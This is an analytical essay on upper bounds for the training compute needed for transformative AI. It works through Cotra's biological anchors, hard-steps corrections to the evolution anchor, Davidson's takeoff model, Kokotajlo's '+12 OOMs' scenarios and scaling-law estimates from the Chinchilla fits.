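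Lin raises the possibility of getting an upper bound by defining a search space and counting the compute needed to try everything in it, but that bound would be too large to be useful. Cotra puts the information in the human genome at 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, which allows about 10^1,800,000,000 different sequences. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived, so evolution tried only a tiny fraction of those sequences. It succeeded because it could reach intelligence through small changes that kept helping. A search space that researchers designed might contain intelligence but no such path to it.

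A commenter on Lin's post gave at most a 5% probability that the brain has some special design that such a search would miss, even with 10^44 FLOP. The commenter took Lin's figure to be about 50% and thought the gap came from different intuitions. Developments since then have favoured the lower figure. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the assumptions Cotra's contemporaries challenged mostly held up, including the assumption that existing methods would keep improving with scale, although her central date in the 2050s now looks too late.

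### Selection effects and hard steps

Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, this would be true whether most planets with life produce human-level intelligence or only 1 in 10^1000 does. If Earth was one of a few lucky planets, a second run of evolution with the same amount of computation would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

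Philosophers disagree about what a person can infer from the fact that they exist. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of their kind, so the fact that humans evolved favours neither universe. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Easy evolution produces 10^1000 times as many observers, so this assumption overwhelmingly favours it, and the worry about luck mostly disappears. Shulman and Bostrom note that this may be too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. The same assumption also implies that a person should be certain that infinitely many similar observers exist, as long as the idea has any probability to begin with.

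To estimate the luck involved, researchers usually turn to a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Intelligence requires a series of steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if its average waiting time, a, is much longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable, so the chance of completing it in time is about T/a. With N hard steps the chances multiply, and a further factor of N! accounts for the order:

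chance of success ≈ T^N / (N! × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N).

If success requires N unlikely steps, doubling the available time makes it 2^N times as likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have used the same model to describe cancer since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the risk rises as a power of age.

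Erdil used the model to correct the evolution anchor. He took the odds from Hanson's work on alien civilizations that expand rapidly through space, in which the median scenario has one such civilization per 10^20 planets. A search k times as long has k^N times the chance of success, so if the Earth's chance of producing intelligence was also 1 in 10^20, success becomes likely when k^N = 10^20. That gives k = 10^(20/N), a correction of 20/N orders of magnitude.

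| Hard steps (N) | Correction (orders of magnitude) | Evolution anchor after the correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

The power law holds only while the chance of success is small, but this makes little difference. For ten equally hard steps, an exact calculation gives even odds after about 200 times as long, compared with 100 times under the power law.

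The correction shrinks as N grows because it assumes one long search. Repeating Earth's history on 10^20 separate planets would take 10^61 FLOP for any N, and nearly all of those planets would run out of time partway through. A long search keeps the steps it has completed, and a simulated planet has no ageing sun to end the run. Erdil relied here on a comment by John Schulman, who argued that running many independent computations and picking one is much less useful than running a single computation for longer.

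The number of hard steps therefore matters a lot, and the timing of events on Earth offers some evidence about it. On planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some locks would normally take seconds, others up to 100 hours. Among the rare burglars who finish in time, the hardest locks all take about equally long, because anyone who got stuck on one of them didn't finish and isn't counted.

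Hanson and colleagues applied this to the Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. N hard steps would divide that period into N + 1 roughly equal parts. Taking the 1.1 billion years still to come as one part gives about 4 steps, while taking the 0.4 billion years before life appeared gives about 12. They settled on a middle value of 6 steps and a plausible range of 3 to 12, which would make the correction 1.7 to 6.7 orders of magnitude. This is close to Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably no more than 6 orders of magnitude.

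The same timing might remove the need for the correction. Erdil argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, which is very short for a hard step. With six hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the chance that a particular one takes under 10 million years is about 1%. If everything since the early apes was easy, and researchers can start from something as capable as an ape, then the lucky steps came earlier and researchers don't have to repeat them. But the anchor starts from a far more primitive nervous system, so any hard steps between the first neurons and the apes would still require the correction.

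It is also unclear when the wait for human intelligence began. It may have begun with the first animals, hundreds of millions of years ago, and a wait that long fits a hard step very well. Carter himself suggested that one hard step was the final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, found the origin of *Homo sapiens* in every list of candidates they surveyed. The timing is good evidence against several hard steps in the last 10 million years, but it can't exclude a single one that ended in that period.

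The most popular candidates for unlikely steps are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. The evolution anchor begins with animals that already have neurons, so researchers would not have to repeat the first four steps, and the last might be the only one that counts. If the combined odds of all five were 1 in 10^20 and each step was equally unlikely, the last had odds of 1 in 10^4, and the correction is four orders of magnitude. If the last step accounts for most of the improbability, the correction approaches 20 orders of magnitude.

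Octopuses, crows and elephants became clever separately from humans. Octopuses have memory and use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Selection effects guarantee only that humans will find intelligence in their own ancestry, so Shulman and Bostrom take these cases as evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds isn't extremely hard. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which appear to have evolved only once, or the step to human-level intelligence, which no other lineage has reached, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

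Mills and colleagues reject the premise that any hard steps are necessary. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each appeared after conditions allowed it. If so, humans arrived late because geological change was slow, and there may be no luck to correct for. They don't claim to have refuted the older model, and they acknowledge that the five candidate steps are spaced about as evenly as it predicts, on average 0.84 billion years apart.

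The most serious doubt is about the odds of 1 in 10^20, which nobody has measured. With Shulman and Bostrom's 1 in 10^1000, even ten hard steps would leave a correction of 100 orders of magnitude. Hanson and colleagues also allow for "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately. Evolution gets only one chance at these, so more time doesn't improve the odds. Researchers running evolution on a computer could save its state before such a step and retry from there, but only if they recognized the failure and knew how far back to go.

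### Why much less could be enough

The evolution anchor assumes that researchers would have to repeat all of natural selection's wasted computation. Cotra points to oversized populations and noisy tests, and Shulman and Bostrom describe several other kinds of waste. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, which uses energy, delays maturity, and is worth little to an animal that will probably die young. Much of the selection that occurs is driven by contests between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always killed their carriers also keep recurring.

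Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save many orders of magnitude, perhaps 5, 10 or 25. Starting from 10^41 FLOP, the first two savings would leave 10^36 and 10^31 FLOP. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in ten seconds, so it makes sense only against a much higher starting figure. Their own count, based on insect brains and on neuron models of varying detail, ran as high as 10^44 FLOP/s for a full year, or about 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

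Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, also gets more information from each trial than natural selection does. A mutation is a random change, and the only feedback is how many offspring the animal leaves. Gradient descent computes a useful direction in which to change each parameter, for all of them at once, using only twice the compute needed to make the prediction. A blind search could get the same information by changing one parameter slightly at a time, but for a model with 405 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1, that would take 405 billion extra predictions. In this worst case for blind search, gradient descent takes about 11 orders of magnitude less compute. The real advantage is smaller, because a blind search can make progress without measuring every parameter, and sexual reproduction lets evolution test many mutations together.

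Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and Cotra acknowledges that it might get stuck in poor solutions before reaching a transformative one. It also works within a network that somebody has already designed. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will do most of this design work, with automated searches adjusting a few settings such as the number of layers. Human researchers would then do the part of evolution's search that gradient descent can't.

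Direct evidence shows that some evolved abilities can be reproduced with little compute. Cotra mentions recognizing objects and controlling movement, both of which natural selection strongly favoured. Systems that recognize objects well have needed far less training compute than Grok 4, whose training run used less than the estimated compute for one minute of evolution. This comparison somewhat overstates machine learning's advantage, because evolution was also shaping every other animal trait and had no human-labelled pictures. It also covers only abilities that machines have acquired so far. If one essential ability is much harder to reproduce than the rest, success with the others is little evidence of how much compute it would need.

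### Which adjustments matter

An adjustment loosens the bound if it replaces 10^41 FLOP with a higher figure that would still be enough, and breaks it if it leaves no figure that anyone could confidently call enough. Adjustments that reduce the compute needed do neither, because 10^41 FLOP would still be enough.

| Adjustment | Change to 10^41 FLOP | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| One coarse world that all animals share | Less than one part in a hundred million | None |
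| Surroundings that cost as much as each nervous system | Doubles it | Loosens it slightly |
| A Minecraft computer for every worm | Up 7.7 orders of magnitude | Loosens it greatly |
| Simulation of every atom | Up 19 orders of magnitude, probably many more | Breaks it, if intelligence needs such detail |
| No searchable space that contains intelligence | No amount is enough | Breaks it |
| Odds of 1 in 10^20, with 3 to 12 hard steps | Up 1.7 to 6.7 orders of magnitude | Loosens it |
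| Odds of 1 in 10^20, with 1 or 2 hard steps | Up 10 to 20 orders of magnitude | Loosens it so far that it is of little use |
| Much worse odds, or try-once steps that a search can't repeat | No known limit | Breaks it |
| Less waste than natural selection | Down perhaps 5 to 10 orders of magnitude | Leaves it intact |
| Gradient descent in place of blind search | Down by an unknown amount, at most about 11 orders of magnitude in the example | Leaves it intact |

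## Where the figures of 10^35 and 10^36 FLOP come from

Researchers hope to waste far less computation than natural selection did, so forecasters have looked for smaller amounts that might also be enough. They often cite 10^35 and 10^36 FLOP, both with the algorithms of 2020. Both figures go back to Cotra and began as median estimates, which the true requirement was as likely to exceed as not. Neither can serve as an upper bound without a further argument that it would very probably be enough. Kokotajlo (2021) made that argument for 10^35 FLOP in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*.

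### The price of a brain-sized network

Cotra gave most weight to estimates that start from the human brain as it works today, not from its evolutionary past. She imagined a neural network of ordinary 2020 design, large enough to do somewhat more computation per second than a brain, and worked out what it would take to train:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets through in one second, however fast the computer runs.
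- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α turn the number of parameters into a number of data points, each of which lasts one horizon. She estimated them from existing models, with central values of about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. An exponent of 0.8 means that a network ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

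She used 10^16 for F, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. To get P, she noted that common network designs perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. A model working at human speed would need to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. For comparison, people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, and dividing F by that gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

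The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14, roughly two for each parameter. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the whole calculation is

10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The data term has been fairly accurate. For a network the size of Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.3 trillion data points, while Meta used about 16 trillion tokens. Part of that difference is deliberate, since developers often train a model for longer than necessary so that a smaller, cheaper model performs well. An error of up to a factor of five is also small compared with the uncertainty about H.

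### Why the horizon matters so much

A language model that predicts text finds out after every token whether it guessed right, so its horizon is about a second. Someone who learns to run a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Because H multiplies everything else, nine orders of magnitude in the horizon become nine orders of magnitude in the training run. She divided the range into three equal bands:

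| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Product of the central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Her medians are lower than the simple products, by a factor of 20 for the short horizon and 2 for the long one. She gave each factor a whole distribution instead of a single value, and the middle of the combined result need not equal the product of the middles. (Her text puts the lower end of the long band at 8.8 hours, but a median of one year only fits a lower end of 1.7 weeks.)

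The case for a long horizon starts from how slowly training algorithms learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while human professionals need a few years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do, and that researchers were unlikely to write an algorithm that learns that efficiently by hand. Training would have to produce the ability to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution produced this ability in animals, but selection could compare two slightly different learners only after they had lived and reproduced. If training also has to wait to see how well each learner does, each data point might last months or years.

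She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can judge a step by whether it is likely to help later, as adults praise a child for brushing their teeth long before any cavities would appear. A long chain of reasoning consists of short steps that a model could learn separately. Skills from short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat strong human players in games of about 20 minutes because its excellent combat made up for mediocre strategy.

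When training mixes short and long tasks, the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her examples, the possible timescales run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000, and nobody in 2020 had a good way to choose between those shares.

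Progress since then is evidence for the shorter horizons. Language models still learn mostly by predicting the next token, then practise tasks that last minutes or hours, and they can now complete programming projects that take people many hours. The long-horizon case requires 6.5 × 10^14 year-long episodes, as much experience as eight billion people accumulate in 80,000 years, and no developer gave these models anything like that much data. Some essential skill, such as running a research programme for years, may still need long episodes. But if most useful abilities needed them, models shouldn't have come this far without them.

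### Six anchors and their midpoint

Cotra uses six biological comparisons, or anchors, and three of them are her horizon bands. The other three are based on evolution, a human lifetime and the human genome, and the evolution anchor is the highest of those three.

A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or by the age of 32, which is only ten times as much as AlphaStar's training run. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person sees and partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She then reduced the probability of everything below 10^27 FLOP and ruled out everything below 10^23, reasoning that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a hugely profitable model. That moved the median of the lifetime anchor to about 10^28 FLOP.

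The genome anchor uses the same formula as the brain-sized networks, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. It uses the genome's size because evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than among the brains themselves. The median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, since each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations a second, compared with at most a thousand or so in an ordinary design. She found the genome more plausible as a hint about how much of a model's training must involve long tasks.

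She also tried both approaches on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. For a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with a horizon of an hour, ordinary scaling gave 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (She prints 10^11 parameters in this calculation, but the result matches the 3 × 10^9 she mentions just before it.) The genome approach put the cost at a couple of million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to train models that learn complex new skills within minutes, which she took as evidence against the lower estimate.

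Her final weights were:

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% |

The medium-horizon network is in the middle of the mixture, with 35% of the weight on anchors that require less compute and 35% on anchors that require more, so the mixture's midpoint must be near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo measured her published curve with a ruler and put the midpoint at about 10^35 FLOP.

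In Cotra's report, 10^35 FLOP has roughly even odds of being enough. She was much more confident about larger runs, putting 80% on the chance that the long-horizon estimate or something requiring less compute would work. A sufficiency bound based on her probabilities would have to be at least 10^38 FLOP, and probably as high as the evolution anchor.

### Davidson's 10^36

The higher figure became well known through Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which models how fast AI would improve as it approached human ability. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if companies could profitably put it to work on that task within a year, whether or not they do.

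To simulate this, he needed to know what level of compute corresponds to each level of ability. In his best-guess scenario, a run of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of the tasks, and a run of 10^36 produces AI that can do all of them. At each step, the simulation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute of the largest run = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

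It then looks up how many tasks AI can do at that level. Those tasks no longer depend on human labour, so research on chips and algorithms speeds up and the economy grows. This raises all three quantities at the next step. The simulated transition is complete when effective compute reaches 10^36 FLOP and there are enough chips to run the resulting AI in place of human workers.

Davidson describes 10^36 FLOP as his median for the training requirement, not a ceiling. It marks the end of the transition in one scenario. When he ran the model many times to capture his uncertainty, he drew the requirement from the same distribution as Cotra, which includes much larger values. His requirement is for AI that can do every cognitive task, which is a higher bar than Cotra's because AI could transform the world before reaching it. He assumes that experts in 2020 could have built such AI with 10^36 FLOP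 and two to five years to experiment with that compute. The model does not include any shortage of data or training environments.

The figure of 10^36 also limits how far apart the two levels of ability can be. Davidson thought that the best AI of 2023, scaled up 300 times to about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, would still fall short of performing 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap between 20% and full automation is then at most nine orders of magnitude. (He first derives a limit of 7.5 orders of magnitude from the largest run to date, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the correct figure is 11.5.) His best guess was four, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

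Kokotajlo admired Davidson's model, but his median in 2021 was 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about three million times lower than Davidson's 10^36 and below even Cotra's short-horizon estimate. He also reduced the gap between the training compute needed for 20% automation and for full automation from four orders of magnitude to two. Two people who accepted the same framework differed by more than six orders of magnitude on its most important input, which is a good reason not to treat 10^36 as a finding.

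### A trillion times more compute

Cotra had asked how much compute a certain kind of AI would take. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who wrote his 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, instead assumed an amount of compute and asked what people could do with it. In his scenario, every computer on Earth becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as in real life, but DeepMind trains its StarCraft program with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. Kokotajlo asked whether transformative AI would then exist by the end of 2020.

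The figure of 10^35 is close to the midpoint of Cotra's distribution, and he didn't derive it independently. His question therefore directly tested whether 50% was the right probability to give it. To make the answer easier to judge, he described five projects that could use the budget.

OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, or about as many as a human brain has synapses. AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. OmegaStar trains on all 30,000 or so games in a large online shop, for as long on each as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft, in the hope that it learns skills that carry over between games. It also learns to predict text, images and video, and talks to billions of people.

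Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model with 10^17 parameters, more than half a million times the size of GPT-3, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video. Users build a library of functions from it, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones or checking a claim against search results. Other functions combine these into large "bureaucracies" that plan and carry out long tasks. An evolutionary search then creates 50,000 bureaucracies, runs each for 100 million calls to the model, keeps the best and repeats this for 50,000 generations.

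Crystal Nights, a project named after a short story, reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimates that this would take a million times more compute than the budget allows, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than nature. It could gain efficiency by starting with large-brained land animals instead of worms and by making big brains need little energy to maintain.

Skunkworks uses the compute for engineering. It is based on antennas that NASA designed with an evolutionary search. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency and took fewer months of work than a human contractor's pair, which reached 38%. Kokotajlo imagined simulations a million times more detailed, with 1,000 variations of each design over 1,000 generations.

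Neuromorph scans a human brain, builds a simulation that resembles the scan, fills in the unknown details at random and runs it for a simulated year. A search then varies those details over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each. Each neuron follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed description of how nerve cells fire, and takes 1.2 million FLOP per second to simulate.

Most of his budgets are right to within a factor of ten:

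| Project | Calculation | Result (FLOP) | Kokotajlo's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar, games only | 30,000 games × 10^30 | 3 × 10^34 | 10^34 |
| Amp(GPT-7), training the model | 6 × 10^17 parameters × 10^17 data points | 6 × 10^34 | 10^34 |
| Amp(GPT-7), evolving the bureaucracies | 50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^34 | 1.5 × 10^35 |
| Crystal Nights | 10^41 ÷ 10^6 | 10^35 | 10^35 |
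| Skunkworks | 10^6 times the detail × 10^6 designs | 10^12 times the cost of one simulation today | none |
| Neuromorph | 10^17 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 10^10 brains | 3 × 10^34 | 10^35 |

His clearest error is in the language model estimate. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the model would use 60% of the budget, not the 10% he allowed. He also overestimated the compute for the evolutionary search by counting 6 FLOP per parameter, when running a finished model takes only 2, as a commenter pointed out. With both corrections, the project needs 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, almost exactly what is available.

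He also counted only one token per call, which is a less obvious problem. A call that reads a document and writes a plan might use 1,000 tokens, and the search would then take 5 × 10^37 FLOP. To stay within the compute budget, the project could run only about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations. That is still a large search, so the mistake weakens the example but doesn't invalidate it.

### How likely it is to be enough

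Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%. His own reasoning pointed to 99%, but he lowered it to allow for unknown problems and for people who disagreed. Only one of the five projects has to succeed, and he couldn't think of a plausible world in which they all failed. Joe Carlsmith, whose survey of brain computation Cotra had used, gave 65%. These are informed guesses, and the range from Cotra's 50% to Kokotajlo's 90% is the best available measure of how uncertain the bound is. If the 90% is right, a run of 10^36 FLOP is at least as likely to be enough, since it could do everything a smaller run could.

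The five projects are also not fully independent, because OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on large networks continuing to improve with size. After talking to sceptics, Kokotajlo wrote that one way his answer could be wrong was that this improvement might stop. GPT had improved steadily over about five orders of magnitude, but that did not guarantee the same over the next five. He gave a 20% probability that progress would level off within six orders of magnitude. If it did, he expected Amp(GPT-7) to fail, and probably OmegaStar too, but he expected the other three projects to be less affected.

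Five years later, training runs have covered much of that range, and models have kept improving throughout. The largest known run has grown from about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, and algorithms have also improved. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that effective compute, which counts both gains, grows about twelvefold a year, with roughly 40% of the gain coming from algorithms. Five years at that rate would multiply effective compute by about 250,000, which is a little over five of the twelve orders of magnitude in the thought experiment.

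The test isn't clean, because Kokotajlo asked about the methods of 2020 and some recent gains came from later ideas about reinforcement learning. Forethought also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given quality but don't change how steeply that requirement rises for higher quality. If each step up in quality takes many times more compute than the last, that remains true after a year of algorithmic progress. Scaling can therefore continue exactly as predicted and still improve quality less per additional order of magnitude of compute than people hope.

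Neuromorph drew the most detailed criticism. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why nobody had done the same with the worm *C. elegans*. Simulating its 302 neurons for a day, with 100 generations of 100 worms, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that a worm may be harder to simulate per neuron than a human, because its genes can specify every cell individually. The human genome is far too small to do this for a human brain, so the brain must rely on general rules and learning. Shah answered that even if worms were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost $300.

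Shah's deeper objection was that such a project involves many details, such as how to wire the neurons and feed in signals from the senses, and that people discover how hard some of them are only when they try. This seems right, and it applies to all five projects to some degree. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to work, but still put its chances above 50%, which looks too high. But AI has progressed since 2021 without simulated brains, so the failure to simulate a worm is very little evidence about whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough by another route.

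A shortage of data is a more serious problem. The 10^17 data points for GPT-7 are about 6,000 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, and Kokotajlo assumed that the world's text, audio and video could supply them. Developers have since found ways to turn compute into training data, by having models write practice material or attempt tasks that a program can check. These methods work best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They give some support to the idea that vastly more compute could make up for missing data, though nobody has tried them at close to this scale.

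Compute can't replace measurements of the physical world as easily. A commenter with aerospace experience said that engineers lack good experimental data for simulating some problems, such as how fuel sloshes in weightlessness. Kokotajlo largely agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks. He thought more compute would make simulations more useful but wasn't sure they would become useful enough to transform anything. He was more confident about Crystal Nights because its virtual world has to be rich enough to reward intelligence but doesn't have to be accurate.

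Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, accepted that the projects would produce impressive systems but asked how these would change the world. An AI that plays 30,000 games brilliantly has no obvious effect on the economy. Kokotajlo answered that OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan and would understand their own situation, and that they could automate much of the economy and speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman still found it hard to see how, and Kokotajlo agreed that somebody should write out the steps. Davidson later modelled some of them, with more compute leading to more automated tasks and then to faster research, but his figures for the compute needed to automate different tasks are guesses.

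Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability in a field, enough to take an average practitioner past about 84% of colleagues. The estimate is based partly on exams on which GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Twelve tenfold increases would go far beyond the range of human ability, where the scale means little. Exam results are also weak evidence about economic effects. But language models have since gone from answering exam questions to doing paid programming work, including work on AI itself, so it is much easier than it was in 2021 to see how a text predictor could speed up research.

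Kokotajlo also used his answer to argue that much smaller runs could be enough. Someone who gives 10^35 FLOP an 80% chance of being enough has to spread that probability over all the amounts below it. In an exchange in *Review of fun with 12 OOMs of compute*, he argues that even a person who strongly resisted the idea of early transformative AI would put about 20% on 10^29 FLOP or less. He saw no good reason to be far more confident in a requirement of 10^34 than in one of 10^36, given how little anyone knew. Carlsmith gave 10^29 FLOP a similar probability, 25%.

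His critic compared this to arguing about the price of a product by describing a way to make it with a trillion dollars. The comparison is fair for the five projects. They are designed to use an enormous amount of compute, and most would be impossible with a millionth of it, so their success at 10^35 FLOP would be little evidence about what 10^29 FLOP could achieve. Estimating the probability for smaller runs requires other evidence, such as how quickly existing models improve as they grow.

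## Upper bounds from scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it learns from. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used one to estimate how much compute would be enough, without comparing models to brains or evolution. They reasoned that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as good at that work. The scaling law then gives the size of the training run at which the expert should no longer be able to tell them apart.

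### From prediction error to a judge's confidence

Barnett and Besiroglu took their formula from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. L is the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The published fitted values of the other constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

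Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. If E is exactly this unavoidable loss, then L − E measures how much the model's predictions differ from human writing. It also equals the average evidence each token gives a judge deciding whether a human or the model wrote the text.

An ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts at even odds. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The judge is right nine times out of ten and wrong once, so the net evidence at the end averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Human experts miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the reading time by a slowdown factor s:

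k = 1.76 × s / (L − E),

where k is the number of tokens the expert has to read. They illustrate k with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the gap L − E is about 0.25. An ideal judge would identify its writing after 7 tokens, and an expert who is 53 times slower would need about 380.

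### The compute for one scientific paper

Barnett and Besiroglu chose science as the task because automating it would probably transform the world. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* puts an average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens and the median slowdown at 53.1. For an expert to need the whole paper, the gap must be

L − E = 1.76 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167.

The next step is to find the cheapest run that reaches this gap. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so making the model 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more data. At the cheapest combination, both changes reduce the loss equally, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This splits the gap into 0.0075 for the model's limited size and 0.0091 for its limited data. Solving for each gives

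- N = (406.4 / 0.0075)^(1/0.34) ≈ 8 × 10^13 parameters
- D = (410.7 / 0.0091)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4 × 10^16 tokens
- training compute = 6 × N × D ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

The result is extremely sensitive to the length of the text. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, k grows as compute to the power αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.154. Ten times more compute therefore makes the convincing text only 1.4 times longer, and making it ten times longer takes about 3 million times more compute.

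The estimate is also sensitive to the fitted constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a figure and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. Their values are A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which reduce the compute for one paper by a factor of about 120, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI expects that a single training run could use the same amount by 2030.

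Being convincing over the length of one paper may also be too low a bar. *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' explanation of the method, points out that someone could reasonably ask a model to be convincing over a larger body of literature. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Text the model must match | Judge | Original constants (FLOP) | Corrected constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
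| One paper (5,600 tokens) | Expert, 53 times slower than ideal | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 21,000 tokens | Expert, 53 times slower than ideal | 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Ten papers (56,000 tokens) | Expert, 53 times slower than ideal | 7 × 10^37 | 7 × 10^34 |
| One paper | Ideal | 4 × 10^42 | 8 × 10^38 |

### The published range and Barnett's own view

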